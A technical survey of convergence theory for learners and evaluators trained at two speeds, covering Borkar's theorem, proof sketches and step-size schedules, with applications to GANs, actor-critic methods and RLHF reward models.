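# Convergence guarantees for a learner and an evaluator trained at two speeds

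## What it means for a learner and its evaluator to converge

Some machine-learning systems train two models at once, a learner that produces outputs and an evaluator that scores them. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the learner is a generator that makes synthetic images and the evaluator is a discriminator that classifies images as real or synthetic. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, the learner is the actor, a policy for choosing actions, and the evaluator is a critic that estimates how much reward the policy will collect. In chatbot training, the learner is a language model (also called a policy, since it chooses what to write) and the evaluator is a reward model that predicts which answers people would prefer.

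A model can train alone against a fixed score, but when a learner and an evaluator train together, each change in the learner alters the evaluator's training data, and each change in the evaluator alters the score that the learner is trained to increase. The two may settle, but they may also cycle indefinitely or diverge to extreme values. Two-timescale stochastic approximation, which goes back to a 1997 theorem by Vivek Borkar, gives conditions under which they settle. The central requirement is that one side learns much faster than the other.

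### The two updates

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let θ stand for the learner's parameters and w for the evaluator's. Each side has a loss, a number that training pushes down. The gradient of the loss measures how steeply it rises as each parameter rises, so a small move against the gradient lowers the loss. The step size, or learning rate, sets how far each move goes. Computing the exact gradient would take all the data there is, so in practice each step uses a small random batch, which gives the true gradient plus some sampling noise. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, write a step of GAN training in this form:

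θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + a(n) · [h(θₙ, wₙ) + noise]

wₙ₊₁ = wₙ + b(n) · [g(θₙ, wₙ) + noise]

Here h is the direction that lowers the learner's loss, g is the direction that lowers the evaluator's, and a(n) and b(n) are their respective step sizes at step n. The timescale ratio τ is the evaluator's step size divided by the learner's, b(n)/a(n). The two updates are not separate training runs, because h and g each depend on both sets of parameters. This kind of procedure is called stochastic approximation. It searches for a point where some function is zero (here h and g together) by taking small repeated steps when only noisy values of the function are available.

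Noisy sequences are awkward to analyse directly. The usual way round, which Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, calls the "ODE approach", relies on the fact that when steps are small, the noise of many steps averages out and the parameters stay close to a smooth curve. That curve solves a pair of ordinary differential equations, the limiting ODE:

dθ/dt = h(θ, w)

dw/dt = τ · g(θ, w)

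We can then find where training ends by finding where a deterministic flow ends. A point is stable if the flow is at rest there and returns to it after any small enough push.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

A stable point of the updates need not be a sensible outcome of the contest between the two models. Game theory offers two standards for a sensible outcome. At a local Nash equilibrium, neither side can lower its own loss by making a small change alone. This standard suits games in which both players move at the same time. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, study games in which a leader moves first, knowing that a follower will reply with its best response. At a local Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader cannot lower its loss by a small change, given how the follower would reply. When the learner leads, the evaluator's best response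 is λ(θ), the parameters at which the evaluator's training would settle if the learner stayed fixed at θ. In a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain, a local Stackelberg equilibrium is also called a local minmax.

The difference is easiest to see on a landscape where the learner controls the east–west position θ, the evaluator controls the north–south position w, and the height of the ground is −2θ² + 4θw − w². Training moves the learner downhill along its axis and the evaluator uphill along the other. The origin is not a local Nash equilibrium, because the height along the east–west line through it is −2θ², so the learner can get lower by moving alone in either direction. But for any given θ, the ground is highest at w = 2θ, which is the evaluator's best response. These high points form a diagonal ridge whose height is 2θ², which is lowest at the origin. The origin is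 therefore a local Stackelberg equilibrium, since a learner that accounts for the evaluator's response cannot do better by moving away.

### Why separate speeds might help

On this landscape, whether training converges to the origin depends on the relative learning rates of the learner and the evaluator. The limiting ODE is dθ/dt = 4θ − 4w for the learner and dw/dt = τ(4θ − 2w) for the evaluator, where τ is the evaluator's learning rate divided by the learner's. The learner's own term pushes the pair outwards at rate 4, while the evaluator's own term damps the motion at rate 2τ. With equal learning rates (τ = 1), the push is stronger and the pair spirals away from the origin. Once τ exceeds 2, the damping is stronger and the pair spirals in.

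The general argument takes the separation to its limit. During the time that a very fast evaluator needs to settle, a slow learner hardly moves; Borkar's word for the slow side is "quasi-static". The evaluator's equation can therefore be solved with θ held constant, and it leads to λ(θ). On the learner's much longer clock the evaluator has always just caught up, so w can be replaced by λ(θ) throughout, which leaves a single equation:

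dθ/dt = h(θ, λ(θ))

In the landscape, this substitution gives dθ/dt = 4θ − 8θ = −4θ, so θ decays to zero. The substitution replaces a problem that couples two sets of parameters with two simpler problems that can be solved one after the other.

A nested loop could achieve the same effect by training the evaluator to completion after every step of the learner. Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the two-timescale scheme as a special way of implementing such a loop, with the advantage that the outer loop never has to wait for the inner one. In their actor-critic example, the critic updates faster than the actor.

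For GANs, Heusel and colleagues add a more practical reason to change the generator slowly. The discriminator has to learn a new pattern before it can pass it on to the generator through its scores. If the generator changes too fast, the discriminator keeps having to learn new patterns before the generator has learned from the old ones. This is an intuition about the quality of training rather than a step in a proof, but it supports the same conclusion as the mathematics.

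### The frozen evaluator in language-model training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training language models against a learned evaluator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers that people wrote. Annotators then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a reward model on these preferences. The reward model gives an answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The scores are fitted using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer y to another answer y′ is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ is the logistic function. The preferences therefore carry information only about differences between scores. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy,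 to raise its expected score minus a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This KL penalty measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference policy, often the fine-tuned model it started from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors.

In this usual form, developers finish training the reward model before policy optimisation begins and keep it frozen throughout. In the notation above, b(n) and τ are both zero. The evaluator is therefore infinitely slow, whereas the classic results assume that it is faster than the learner. Some pipelines also train a critic alongside the policy, and an actor-critic guarantee might apply to that pair. But the critic only predicts the reward model's scores, and according to *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), recent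 pipelines often use groups of sampled answers instead of a critic.

A frozen reward model stays fitted to the starting policy even as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes this precise. Even with unlimited data, training on answers from the starting policy θ₀ yields only λ(θ₀), the best available fit to human preferences on those answers. As the policy moves, the best fit on its current answers, λ(θ), moves too, and the two typically coincide only at the first step. The score keeps rising while the quality of the answers, as people judge it, stagnates or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. In the landscape, freezing w at zero produces a crude version of this, because the learner's equation becomes dθ/dt = 4θ and θ moves away from the origin forever. A strong enough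 penalty on distance from the starting point would hold the learner back, much as the KL penalty does, but it would not make the frozen evaluator more accurate.

The two-timescale theory becomes relevant once the reward model is trained alongside the policy. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained both in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which first scaled the method up to deep networks, on simulated robots and Atari games. They ran policy training, the collection of human comparisons and reward-model training asynchronously, each feeding the next. They also tested collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long repetitive volleys.

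Developers of language models have mostly been slower to retrain the evaluator on the learner's new outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, noted that reward modelling and policy optimisation can alternate continuously, but most of its comparison data came from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning.

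In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compare the frozen arrangement, which they call offline RLHF, with a periodic and an online version. The periodic version gathers new comparisons from the latest policy every 400 batches, then retrains both models from their initial parameters on all the data so far. Only the online version, which adjusts both models slightly after every batch of 64 prompts, has the form of the two coupled updates.

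In one study, the best online algorithm matched the performance of offline training on 200,000 comparisons with fewer than 20,000, although a larger model took the place of human annotators. The algorithm modeled the reward model's uncertainty to choose informative comparisons. However, earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, and lowering the learning rate only delayed the collapse and reduced performance.

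If the reward model trains close to convergence between policy updates, the fast-evaluator picture applies at least roughly. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) uses this condition to treat repeated RLHF as a Stackelberg game, with the policy as leader and the reward model as follower. Meeting the condition in full takes a lot of compute. Ackermann and colleagues considered retraining the reward model after every policy update, but judged this computationally infeasible and instead retrained it once every several updates.

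### What a guarantee might promise

Saying that a training run "converges" may mean only that its parameters stop moving. In the two-timescale results, this means that θ approaches some θ* and w approaches the matching best response λ(θ*). Stopping alone is a weak guarantee, because a run whose learning rates fall to zero quickly enough will stop wherever it happens to be.

A stronger guarantee is that the pair stops at an equilibrium of the training game, which does not follow from stability. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, point out that in zero-sum games, gradient training with equal learning rates is prone to reaching points that are neither local Nash nor local Stackelberg equilibria. A flat loss curve does not show whether the pair has reached an equilibrium.

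Developers usually want to know whether the resulting policy is good by the standard people care about, but the convergence theorems address only whether the two models stop changing and whether they stop at an equilibrium. The functions h and g contain the losses of the two models, and human judgement affects those losses only through the labels used to train the evaluator. If the evaluator cannot represent what people want, or has learned it only for answers the policy no longer gives, the models can converge to an equilibrium where the policy is poor.

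Gauthier and colleagues work out such a suboptimal equilibrium for a linear reward model. They also ran an experiment with a small neural network as the reward model and a known true utility for every action. Standard training first moved towards the best action and then drifted away from it, even though the reward model was updated throughout. That run took fifteen policy steps for each round of reward-model training, so it is not a clean test of a fast evaluator. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true utility, and a larger one could improve the outcome substantially.

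## Borkar's theorem and its proof

Borkar's four-page paper *Stochastic approximation with two time scales* appeared in *Systems & Control Letters* in 1997. Most of the work in applying its theorem is checking the assumptions. Knowing how the proof uses an assumption makes it easier to judge whether a training run comes close enough to meeting it.

### The six assumptions

As before, h and a(n) are the learner's direction and step size, and g and b(n) are the evaluator's. The assumptions below are from Borkar's 2024 restatement, with the letters swapped so that w is the fast variable.

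- (A1) Lipschitz updates. There is a constant L such that moving the parameters by some distance changes h and g by at most L times that distance.
- (A2) Step sizes. The sums Σa(n) and Σb(n) are infinite, the sums of squares Σa(n)² and Σb(n)² are finite, and a(n)/b(n) tends to zero, which mathematicians write as a(n) = o(b(n)). The timescale ratio τ = b(n)/a(n) therefore grows without limit. The pair a(n) = 1/n and b(n) = 1/n^(2/3) qualifies.
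- (A3) Martingale-difference noise. Given everything that has happened up to step n, the next noise term is zero on average, and its average squared size is at most K(1 + ‖θₙ‖² + ‖wₙ‖²) for some constant K.
- (A4) One best response. For every fixed θ, the equation dw/dt = g(θ, w) has a unique, globally asymptotically stable equilibrium λ(θ), and λ(θ) is itself a Lipschitz function of θ.
- (A5) One resting point for the learner. The slow equation dθ/dt = h(θ, λ(θ)) has a unique, globally asymptotically stable equilibrium θ*.
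- (A6) Bounded iterates. With probability one, ‖θₙ‖ and ‖wₙ‖ stay below some finite limit for the whole run. The limit may differ from run to run.

An equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable if solutions from every starting point converge to it and solutions that start close to it stay close. The second condition matters because even if every solution converges to a point, a tiny disturbance there could still send the parameters far away before they return.

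If all six assumptions hold, (θₙ, wₙ) converges to (θ*, λ(θ*)) almost surely, meaning with probability 1. Vidyasagar (2026) points out in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* that this form of guarantee is attractive because anyone who runs an algorithm gets exactly one run, and can infer less about that run from a result about the average over many runs.

Boundedness (A6) describes how the training run turns out, while the other five assumptions describe the loss functions, the data and the step sizes, which one could in principle examine before training. Borkar notes that boundedness usually needs a separate proof, and much of the later work described below consists of finding one.

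### Putting the updates on a clock

The proof compares the noisy updates with the solution of a differential equation, so it needs a notion of time. Borkar (2008), in *Stochastic Approximation*, introduces the idea with an urn to which someone adds red or black balls one at a time. If x is the current fraction of red balls, the next ball is red with probability p(x). A little algebra shows that the fraction changes by

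xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + 1/(n+1) · [p(xₙ) − xₙ + noise]

where the noise is the difference between the colour that turned up (1 for red, 0 for black) and the probability of red. Now treat the step size 1/(n+1) as a length of time. The sequence becomes a rough numerical solution of dx/dt = p(x) − x, and it converges to the points where that equation is at rest, which are the fractions with p(x) = x.

The step-size conditions (A2) make this comparison work. The steps add up to infinity, so the numerical solution covers unlimited time instead of stopping short of the equilibrium. They also shrink to zero, so the discretization error disappears.

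The finite sum of squared step sizes controls the noise. Boundedness (A6) and the noise assumption (A3) together bound the variance of each noise term, so the total noise added after step n has variance at most a constant times the remaining sum of b(n)², which goes to zero as n grows. With a constant step size, that sum would not go to zero, and the parameters would keep fluctuating around the equilibrium. If the noise had a lasting bias, violating A3, averaging would not remove it, and the updates would follow a shifted equation with a different equilibrium or none.

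Finite sums of squares are sufficient but not always necessary. In *Concentration bounds for two time scale stochastic approximation*, Borkar and Pattathil (2018) assume that large noise values are exponentially rare and note that the step sizes then only have to tend to zero.

In a two-timescale scheme, the learner and the evaluator each have a clock, the running sum of their step sizes, and the gap between the two clocks grows. With step sizes a(n) = 1/n for the learner and b(n) = 1/n^(2/3) for the evaluator, the learner's clock reads about 14 after a million updates and the evaluator's reads about 298. The learner's clock then needs another 1.7 million updates to advance by one unit, during which the evaluator's advances by about 119. If the evaluator settles within a few units of its own time, it has ample time to do so before the learner moves much.

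### The evaluator catches up

The next step makes precise the idea that θ is almost frozen. Karmakar and Bhatnagar (2015), in *Two Timescale Stochastic Approximation with Controlled Markov noise*, do this by rewriting the learner's update in terms of the evaluator's step size:

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + b(n) · (a(n)/b(n)) · [h(θₙ, wₙ) + noise]

These are the same updates, rewritten so that both use the evaluator's step size b(n) and the learner's has an extra factor a(n)/b(n). Since h is Lipschitz (A1) and the parameters are bounded (A6), h is also bounded, so the learner's average movement goes to zero as a(n)/b(n) does. In the limit, the pair follows dθ/dt = 0 and dw/dt = g(θ, w).

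In a real run θ still moves a little, and the proof has to show that this doesn't prevent convergence. Suppose θ moves by at most ρ during a window of length T on the evaluator's clock. The evaluator's path then differs by at most LρT·e^(LT) from the path it would have taken with θ frozen, a standard estimate that Mahadevan and colleagues also use. The exponential can be enormous, so the bound isn't a practical way to predict the lag in a real run. But the proof only requires the bound to tend to zero, which it does because T is fixed and ρ tends to zero. The same argument handles the rounding error and the noise within the window.

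The proof uses the Lipschitz assumption (A1) here to limit how fast small errors grow. Without it, the differential equation might not even have a unique solution that exists for all time. For example, solutions of dx/dt = x² that start at x > 0 reach infinity in finite time, and dx/dt = √|x| has many solutions that start at x = 0.

According to Heusel and colleagues, the 1997 proof gets from closeness to the right equation over one window to convergence by using the "(T, δ)-perturbed" solution, an idea from Hirsch (1989). This is a path made up of stretches of length at least T, each of which stays within δ of a true solution. If the equation has a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium, some T is long enough for every solution starting in the bounded region to get close to that equilibrium. Each stretch then brings the path back near the equilibrium, and the smaller δ is, the closer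 the path stays. Eventually the learner moves slowly enough for any given δ, so the distance between wₙ and λ(θₙ) tends to zero.

If the ratio a(n)/b(n) did not tend to zero, θ would keep moving at some fixed fraction of the evaluator's speed, and the limit would be the coupled equation for both, which may or may not be stable. On the landscape −2θ² + 4θw − w², its solutions spiral outwards at equal learning rates. Vidyasagar mentions actor-critic learning as a practical case where the coupled equation is unstable but becomes stable once one side is fast enough.

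Failure of the best-response assumption (A4) is more serious, because there may then be no well-defined λ(θ) to track. For example, suppose the evaluator follows dw/dt = w − w³ + θ. (The cubic also violates A1 far from the origin, but that does not matter here.) When θ is zero, w can settle at either −1 or 1. If w starts at −1 and θ rises slowly, the lower resting point moves up until it disappears when θ passes about 0.385, and w jumps from about −0.58 to about 1.15. If θ then decreases, w does not jump back until θ falls below about −0.385. However slowly the learner moves, the evaluator's response depends on the path θ took and changes abruptly at two values of θ. The Lipschitz condition on λ rules out such jumps.

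### The learner's own equation

The proof now returns to the learner's clock. Since wₙ is close to λ(θₙ), the learner's direction h(θₙ, wₙ) is close to h(θₙ, λ(θₙ)), and by A1 the error is at most L times the remaining lag. The learner's update therefore has the form

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + a(n) · [h(θₙ, λ(θₙ)) + vanishing error + noise]

This involves θ alone, so the single-equation argument used for the urn applies. The effect of the noise fades because Σa(n)² is finite, the steps cover an infinite span of time because Σa(n) is infinite, and θ follows dθ/dt = h(θ, λ(θ)) to its unique resting point θ* (A5). Since λ is continuous, w then converges to λ(θ*), which completes the proof.

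If A5 fails, the learner may circle forever even with a well-trained evaluator. For example, if θ has two components and the slow equation is a rotation, the evaluator follows θ with a vanishing lag, so its scores are as good as training can make them, but the pair never settles. A fast evaluator removes the instability that comes from outdated scores, but not instability in the learner's own equation.

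The proof uses boundedness (A6) at nearly every stage. The assumption bounds the noise variance, ensures that the product of h and the shrinking ratio a(n)/b(n) still tends to zero, and keeps the starting points of the windows in a region from which solutions settle within a bounded time.

### A worked example

Take one number for each side. The evaluator tries to match the learner, and the learner moves until the evaluator reads 1:

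wₙ₊₁ = wₙ + b(n) · [θₙ − wₙ + noise]

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + a(n) · [1 − wₙ + noise]

With θ frozen, dw/dt = θ − w, so the distance between w and θ shrinks like e^(−t) and the best response is λ(θ) = θ. Substituting this into the learner's equation gives dθ/dt = 1 − θ, whose only resting point is θ = 1. By the theorem, the pair should therefore converge to (1, 1).

To find the lag, subtract the first update from the second and ignore the noise for the moment. The gap θ − w shrinks by the fraction b(n) at each step and grows by a(n)·(1 − w), so it hovers where the two balance:

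θ − w ≈ (a(n)/b(n)) · (1 − w)

w lags behind θ by the ratio of the learner's step size to the evaluator's, times the distance θ still has to travel. If the learner's step is a hundredth of the evaluator's, w is at about 0.495 when θ rises past 0.5.

Noise also makes w scatter around θ, with a standard deviation of roughly σ√(b(n)/2) if each noise term has standard deviation σ. For b(n) = 1/n^(2/3) and σ = 1, this is about 0.07 after a thousand updates and 0.007 after a million. By then θ is close to 1, so its movement causes little lag and nearly all of the remaining gap comes from noise in the evaluator. A bigger evaluator step would reduce the lag caused by θ's movement but increase the scatter caused by noise.

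Borkar and Pattathil prove that the general case has the same structure. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, including a bounded slow update, the distance between the fast variable and its moving target is at most a constant times the sum of the exponentially decaying initial error, the accumulated noise, the size of the fast step, and the ratio of the slow step to the fast one. Their proof leaves the constant unspecified, so the bound shows how the distance scales but can't be used to predict its size in a particular run.

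This example also shows that a run that violates A2 can still converge, although the theorem no longer guarantees it. The example's limiting equation is stable at every fixed τ above zero. Below τ = 4 the pair overshoots and oscillates but still converges, even when both sides learn at the same speed.

### Several best responses, and several places to stop

In the original theorem, A4 and A5 each require a single equilibrium to which every trajectory converges. Neural network loss functions are rarely that simple, and later work has relaxed both conditions.

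Karmakar and Bhatnagar allow the evaluator to have several stable responses for the same θ. Their version of the theorem uses one of these, λ(θ), which only has to attract nearby values of w. But it applies only to runs in which w eventually stays inside a bounded region from which the evaluator would flow to λ(θ) for every θ. They acknowledge that this is much stronger than the corresponding single-timescale requirement, under which the parameters need only keep returning to such a region. The difficulty is that λ(θ) moves with θ, and θ could in principle go anywhere, so no single bounded region contains every λ(θ).

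The cubic evaluator's lower response exists only while θ is below 0.385, and its upper response only while θ is above −0.385. The local theorem requires a response that exists for every θ, so it covers neither unless something keeps the learner within a range where the chosen response exists. Even where the theorem applies, its conclusion is conditional on the evaluator staying in the right region, and it gives no probability that this will happen. Heusel and colleagues base their GAN result on this local version.

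Karmakar and Bhatnagar loosen A5 and do not assume a unique θ*. They prove that θ approaches an "internally chain transitive" set, in which one can travel from any point to any other by following solutions of the slow equation for long stretches, with arbitrarily small jumps in between. A single equilibrium is such a set, but so is a closed loop, so the result does not rule out endless cycling. A stronger result requires further assumptions about the slow equation. For example, if it follows the slope of a loss function downhill and has only isolated equilibria, θ settles at one of them.

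Which outcome the process reaches may depend on luck. In the urn, suppose that p(x) is greater than x whenever the fraction of red is above some threshold and less than x below it. Then the urn fills up almost entirely with one colour, and the first few draws largely decide which. Borkar's textbook takes this model from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who used it to explain how one technology can come to dominate a rival that is no worse. Similarly, when a training run has several stable outcomes, a guarantee of convergence is not enough to predict which one it will reach, and a second run may reach a different one.

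Borkar's 2024 paper covers the case where the evaluator never settles, even with θ held fixed. If the evaluator cycles, the learner responds to the average over the cycle. More generally, the learner responds to an average over some long-run distribution of w that the evaluator's equation leaves unchanged. When several such distributions exist, the theory gives only a set of directions in which the learner might move. The limiting equation then becomes a differential inclusion, meaning that dθ/dt lies in that set. Borkar reports that finding a rule to pick out the relevant distribution remains a challenge.

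*N-Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (Deb and Bhatnagar, 2021) extends the result to more than two speeds, giving conditions under which any number of coupled updates stay bounded and converge. The paper applies this to a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms with added momentum, which means that each step carries over part of the previous one. With suitably chosen momentum parameters, the algorithms converge to the same solution as they do without momentum.

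### Noise that depends on the past

Assumption A3 fits training in which each update draws a fresh random batch from a training set, but not an agent moving through an environment. Each situation the agent faces depends on the previous one, so the recent past helps predict the next error, and the error no longer averages zero given that past.

The usual model is Markovian noise, in which a random state changes at each step with probabilities that depend only on its current value. As long as the state moves around enough, its influence averages out over many steps. The limiting equations then use h and g averaged over the stationary distribution, which is the long-run share of time spent in each state. Karmakar and Bhatnagar also let the transition probabilities depend on θ and w, so the learner can influence its own data, and they do not require the stationary distribution to be unique. They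 assume that the parameters stay bounded and that the states lie in a compact space, which among other things rules out state quantities that can grow without limit.

### Proving boundedness instead of assuming it

The simplest way to ensure boundedness (A6) is projection, which moves any parameter that has left a chosen region back to its edge after each update. But this changes the algorithm, and the parameters may settle at the edge only because the projection keeps them there.

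*A stability criterion for two timescale stochastic approximation schemes* (Lakshminarayanan and Bhatnagar, 2017) gave the first sufficient conditions for a two-timescale scheme to stay bounded. It extended a single-timescale criterion that Borkar and Meyn published in 2000. The criterion is based on evaluating the updates at (cθ, cw) instead of (θ, w), dividing them by c, and letting c grow. If the resulting equations drive both θ and w towards zero, parameters that become very large will shrink again.

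In the worked example, this rescaling leaves the evaluator's update θ − w unchanged, while the learner's update 1 − w becomes 1/c − w, which tends to −w as c grows. The rescaled evaluator still tracks θ, so the rescaled learner follows dθ/dt = −θ and goes to zero. We can therefore prove boundedness for the example and don't need A6 as an assumption.

Lakshminarayanan and Bhatnagar's result covers noise that is independent from step to step. Mahadevan and colleagues extend it to Markovian noise, without projection and without confining the noise to a compact space. Earlier proofs had bounded the size of the fast variable by the size of the slow one at the same step, and with Markovian noise they could not establish such a bound. Their solution is to compare w with the largest θ seen so far:

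‖wₙ‖ ≤ K · (1 + max ‖θₘ‖ over all m ≤ n)

The proof splits the evaluator's timescale into windows and divides both sets of parameters by the largest size they have reached at the start of any window so far. Suppose w has become far larger than θ. After the division, θ is close to zero, so the rescaled best response is also close to zero, and the rescaled equation pulls w towards that response. By the end of the window, the pair is no larger than it was at the start. Within a window, the pair can grow only by a fixed factor, so w can never become far larger than the largest θ so far.

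It remains to bound θ by repeating the same argument on the learner's timescale. If θ grew without limit, its rescaled version would follow an equation that drives it to zero, contradicting the growth. Once θ is known to be bounded, convergence to (θ*, λ(θ*)) follows much as in the 1997 proof.

Mahadevan and colleagues reject an overlapping convergence claim from 2025 because Chandak, Haque and Bambos, who made it, infer from the parameters' bounded average squared size that the parameters themselves are bounded in almost every run. The counterexample is a sequence whose nth term is √n with probability 1/n and zero otherwise. Its average square is always 1. But the probabilities 1/n add up to infinity, so if the terms are independent, then with probability 1 the sequence takes the value √n for infinitely many n and is unbounded. Mahadevan and colleagues also mention that Zhang (2025) has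 checked a single-timescale convergence theorem in the proof assistant Lean, and they name the two-timescale version as future work.

The main application in their paper is TDC(λ), an algorithm that uses data generated by one policy to estimate how much reward another would collect. Its estimates are linear in a fixed set of features, and the policy being evaluated does not change. They leave actor-critic methods, in which the policy learns on the slower timescale, as a possible extension. Although the theorem is general, they verified its assumptions for a much simpler problem than training a policy against an evaluator.

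### The martingale proof

Vidyasagar's paper of March 2026 takes a different route to the same destination. Instead of following solutions of a differential equation from window to window, it uses a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The energy has two parts:

V = (1 − d) · V_S(θ) + d · V_F(θ, w)

V_S grows with the squared distance between θ and θ*, V_F grows with the squared lag between w and λ(θ), and d is a constant between 0 and 1. The proof shows that the expected energy after the next update is at most the current energy plus a small error minus a positive amount. The Robbins–Siegmund theorem, a standard result about random sequences, implies that if the errors have a finite sum, the energy converges and so stays bounded. The parameters also stay bounded, because large parameters would mean large energy.

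This approach tolerates worse noise than A3 does. The noise may be biased if the bias fades quickly enough, and its variance may grow during training if the step sizes shrink fast enough to compensate. Both happen when one estimates a gradient using only the loss values at nearby points that move closer together during training. The approach also gives convergence rates and shows that the lag between w and λ(θ) shrinks faster, in a certain summed sense, than the distance between θ and θ*.

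However, Vidyasagar's remark that boundedness does not depend on the ratio of the step sizes going to zero is too strong. The landscape −2θ² + 4θw − w² is a counterexample. It meets the paper's stability conditions, because the evaluator's equation and the learner's both converge exponentially. Yet if both step sizes equal 1/n, the pair spirals outwards and its distance from the origin grows roughly in proportion to n. The paper's convergence theorem is unaffected because it also requires the ratio to vanish, so the evaluator eventually becomes fast enough.

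The energy argument requires stricter forms of A4 and A5. The evaluator's and learner's equations must both converge exponentially fast from every starting point, whereas the 1997 theorem requires only that they converge. Vidyasagar acknowledges that the martingale method does not work well when there are several solutions. He criticises Borkar and Meyn's rescaling criterion as useless when updates grow more slowly than the parameters, since dividing by c then gives zero in the limit. But his own two-timescale conditions also exclude such updates, because they require the learner's pull towards θ* to grow at least in proportion to its distance from θ*.

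Karmakar and Bhatnagar's local theorem and Borkar's general one do not require a single, globally stable best response, but they assume that the parameters stay bounded. Mahadevan and colleagues and Vidyasagar prove boundedness, but their proofs rely on a pull towards λ(θ) from every starting point, which the other two theorems do not assume. If the evaluator has several stable responses, one therefore needs a separate reason to believe that the parameters will stay bounded, and the local theorem also requires a reason to believe that w will stay near the response it started with.

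## Choosing the two step sizes

Most of the theorem's assumptions concern the losses and the data, which developers only partly control. But developers choose the step sizes, and they can check them against A2 using only arithmetic.

### Which schedules qualify

Suppose the learner's step size is a(n) = n^(−α) and the evaluator's is b(n) = n^(−β). Each sum is infinite if its exponent is at most 1, and each sum of squares is finite if the exponent is above 1/2. The ratio a(n)/b(n) tends to zero if α is larger than β. Together these conditions give

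1/2 < β < α ≤ 1

Multiplying the schedules by constants a₀ and b₀ does not affect A2, but it matters a great deal in a finite run.

With α = 0.9 and β = 0.6, the ratio of the learner's step to the evaluator's is n^(−0.3). It is about 0.13 after 1,000 updates and 0.016 after a million, halving each time the number of updates grows tenfold. Even with the widest gap A2 allows, α = 1 and β just above 1/2, the ratio is still about 0.03 after 1,000 updates. A fine-tuning run of a few thousand updates therefore ends long before the ratio is close to zero.

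How much faster the evaluator must be than the learner depends on the game. On the landscape −2θ² + 4θw − w², the pair converges once the evaluator is more than twice as fast, and the 0.9/0.6 schedule reaches that ratio by the eleventh update. If a game needed an evaluator 50 times as fast, the same schedule would take about 460,000 updates to reach that ratio, and until then the pair would tend to move away from the equilibrium. Borkar's theorem applies to both cases because it concerns only the limit.

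Konda and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Convergence rate of linear two-time-scale stochastic approximation*, explain why theorists let the ratio a(n)/b(n) tend to zero. How small it has to be depends on h and g, which are usually unknown, so a ratio that tends to zero is a "safe choice" because it eventually falls below any threshold. They also note that a large b(n) may make the evaluator oscillate or become unstable, while a large a(n)/b(n) may prolong the initial period before the long-run behaviour sets in. The ratio should therefore fall quickly without b(n) being large, but they found it difficult to say more about what a good schedule looks like.

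### How fast the errors shrink

Konda and Tsitsiklis derived the long-run convergence rates for the case where h and g are linear functions of the parameters. The learner's mean squared distance from θ* eventually shrinks in proportion to a(n), and the evaluator's mean squared lag behind λ(θ) in proportion to b(n). Under the 0.9/0.6 schedule, typical errors therefore scale as n^(−0.45) for the learner and n^(−0.3) for the evaluator.

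The learner's error shrinks faster than the evaluator's, even though the learner relies on the evaluator. As long as the ratio of the learner's step size to the evaluator's tends to zero, the evaluator's schedule has no effect on the learner's limiting error. Each one's error shrinks at the rate set by its own step size, which is called decoupled convergence. In the limit, the learner does as well as it would if the evaluator's noisy equation were solved exactly at every step.

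The worked example from the previous section shows why. There the evaluator's value w tracks θ, and the learner adjusts θ until w equals 1. Solving the evaluator's noisy equation gives w = θ + noise, so the learner's direction becomes 1 − θ plus the learner's own noise minus the evaluator's. The evaluator's noise therefore still affects the learner, but it averages out over many steps. With a(n) = 1/n, b(n) = 1/n^(2/3) and noise of standard deviation 1 on both sides, θ is typically within about 0.0014 of its target after a million updates, which is a fifth of w's scatter around θ.

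Mokkadem and Pelletier (2006), in *Convergence rate and averaging of nonlinear two-time-scale stochastic approximation algorithms*, extend these rates to nonlinear updates. They require h and g to be linear near the equilibrium, up to an error that is at most quadratic in the distance from it. They also assume that the pair converges, so their result gives the asymptotic rate but doesn't prove convergence.

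Of these schedules, α = 1 is the fastest for the learner and makes its mean squared error fall as 1/n. But this works only if a₀ is greater than 1/(2Λ), where Λ is the rate at which the learner's own equation pulls θ towards θ*, and Λ is usually unknown. If a₀ = 1 and Λ = 0.1, the learner's initial distance from θ* shrinks only as n^(−0.1), and about a quarter of it remains after a million updates. To avoid this, Mokkadem and Pelletier choose α below 1 and average each side's parameters over the whole run. Both averages then have typical errors of order 1/√n, and the step sizes can be chosen without knowing Λ.

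Stronger conclusions can require a wider separation between the step sizes. Faizal and Borkar (2023), in *Functional Central Limit Theorem for Two Timescale Stochastic Approximation*, describe how the parameters fluctuate over a stretch of training instead of at a single moment. Their result requires a(n)/b(n)^(3/2) to tend to zero, which for power schedules means α > 1.5β. The 0.9/0.6 schedule and the pair 1/n and 1/n^(2/3) both have α = 1.5β, so neither meets this condition.

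### Bounds for a finite run

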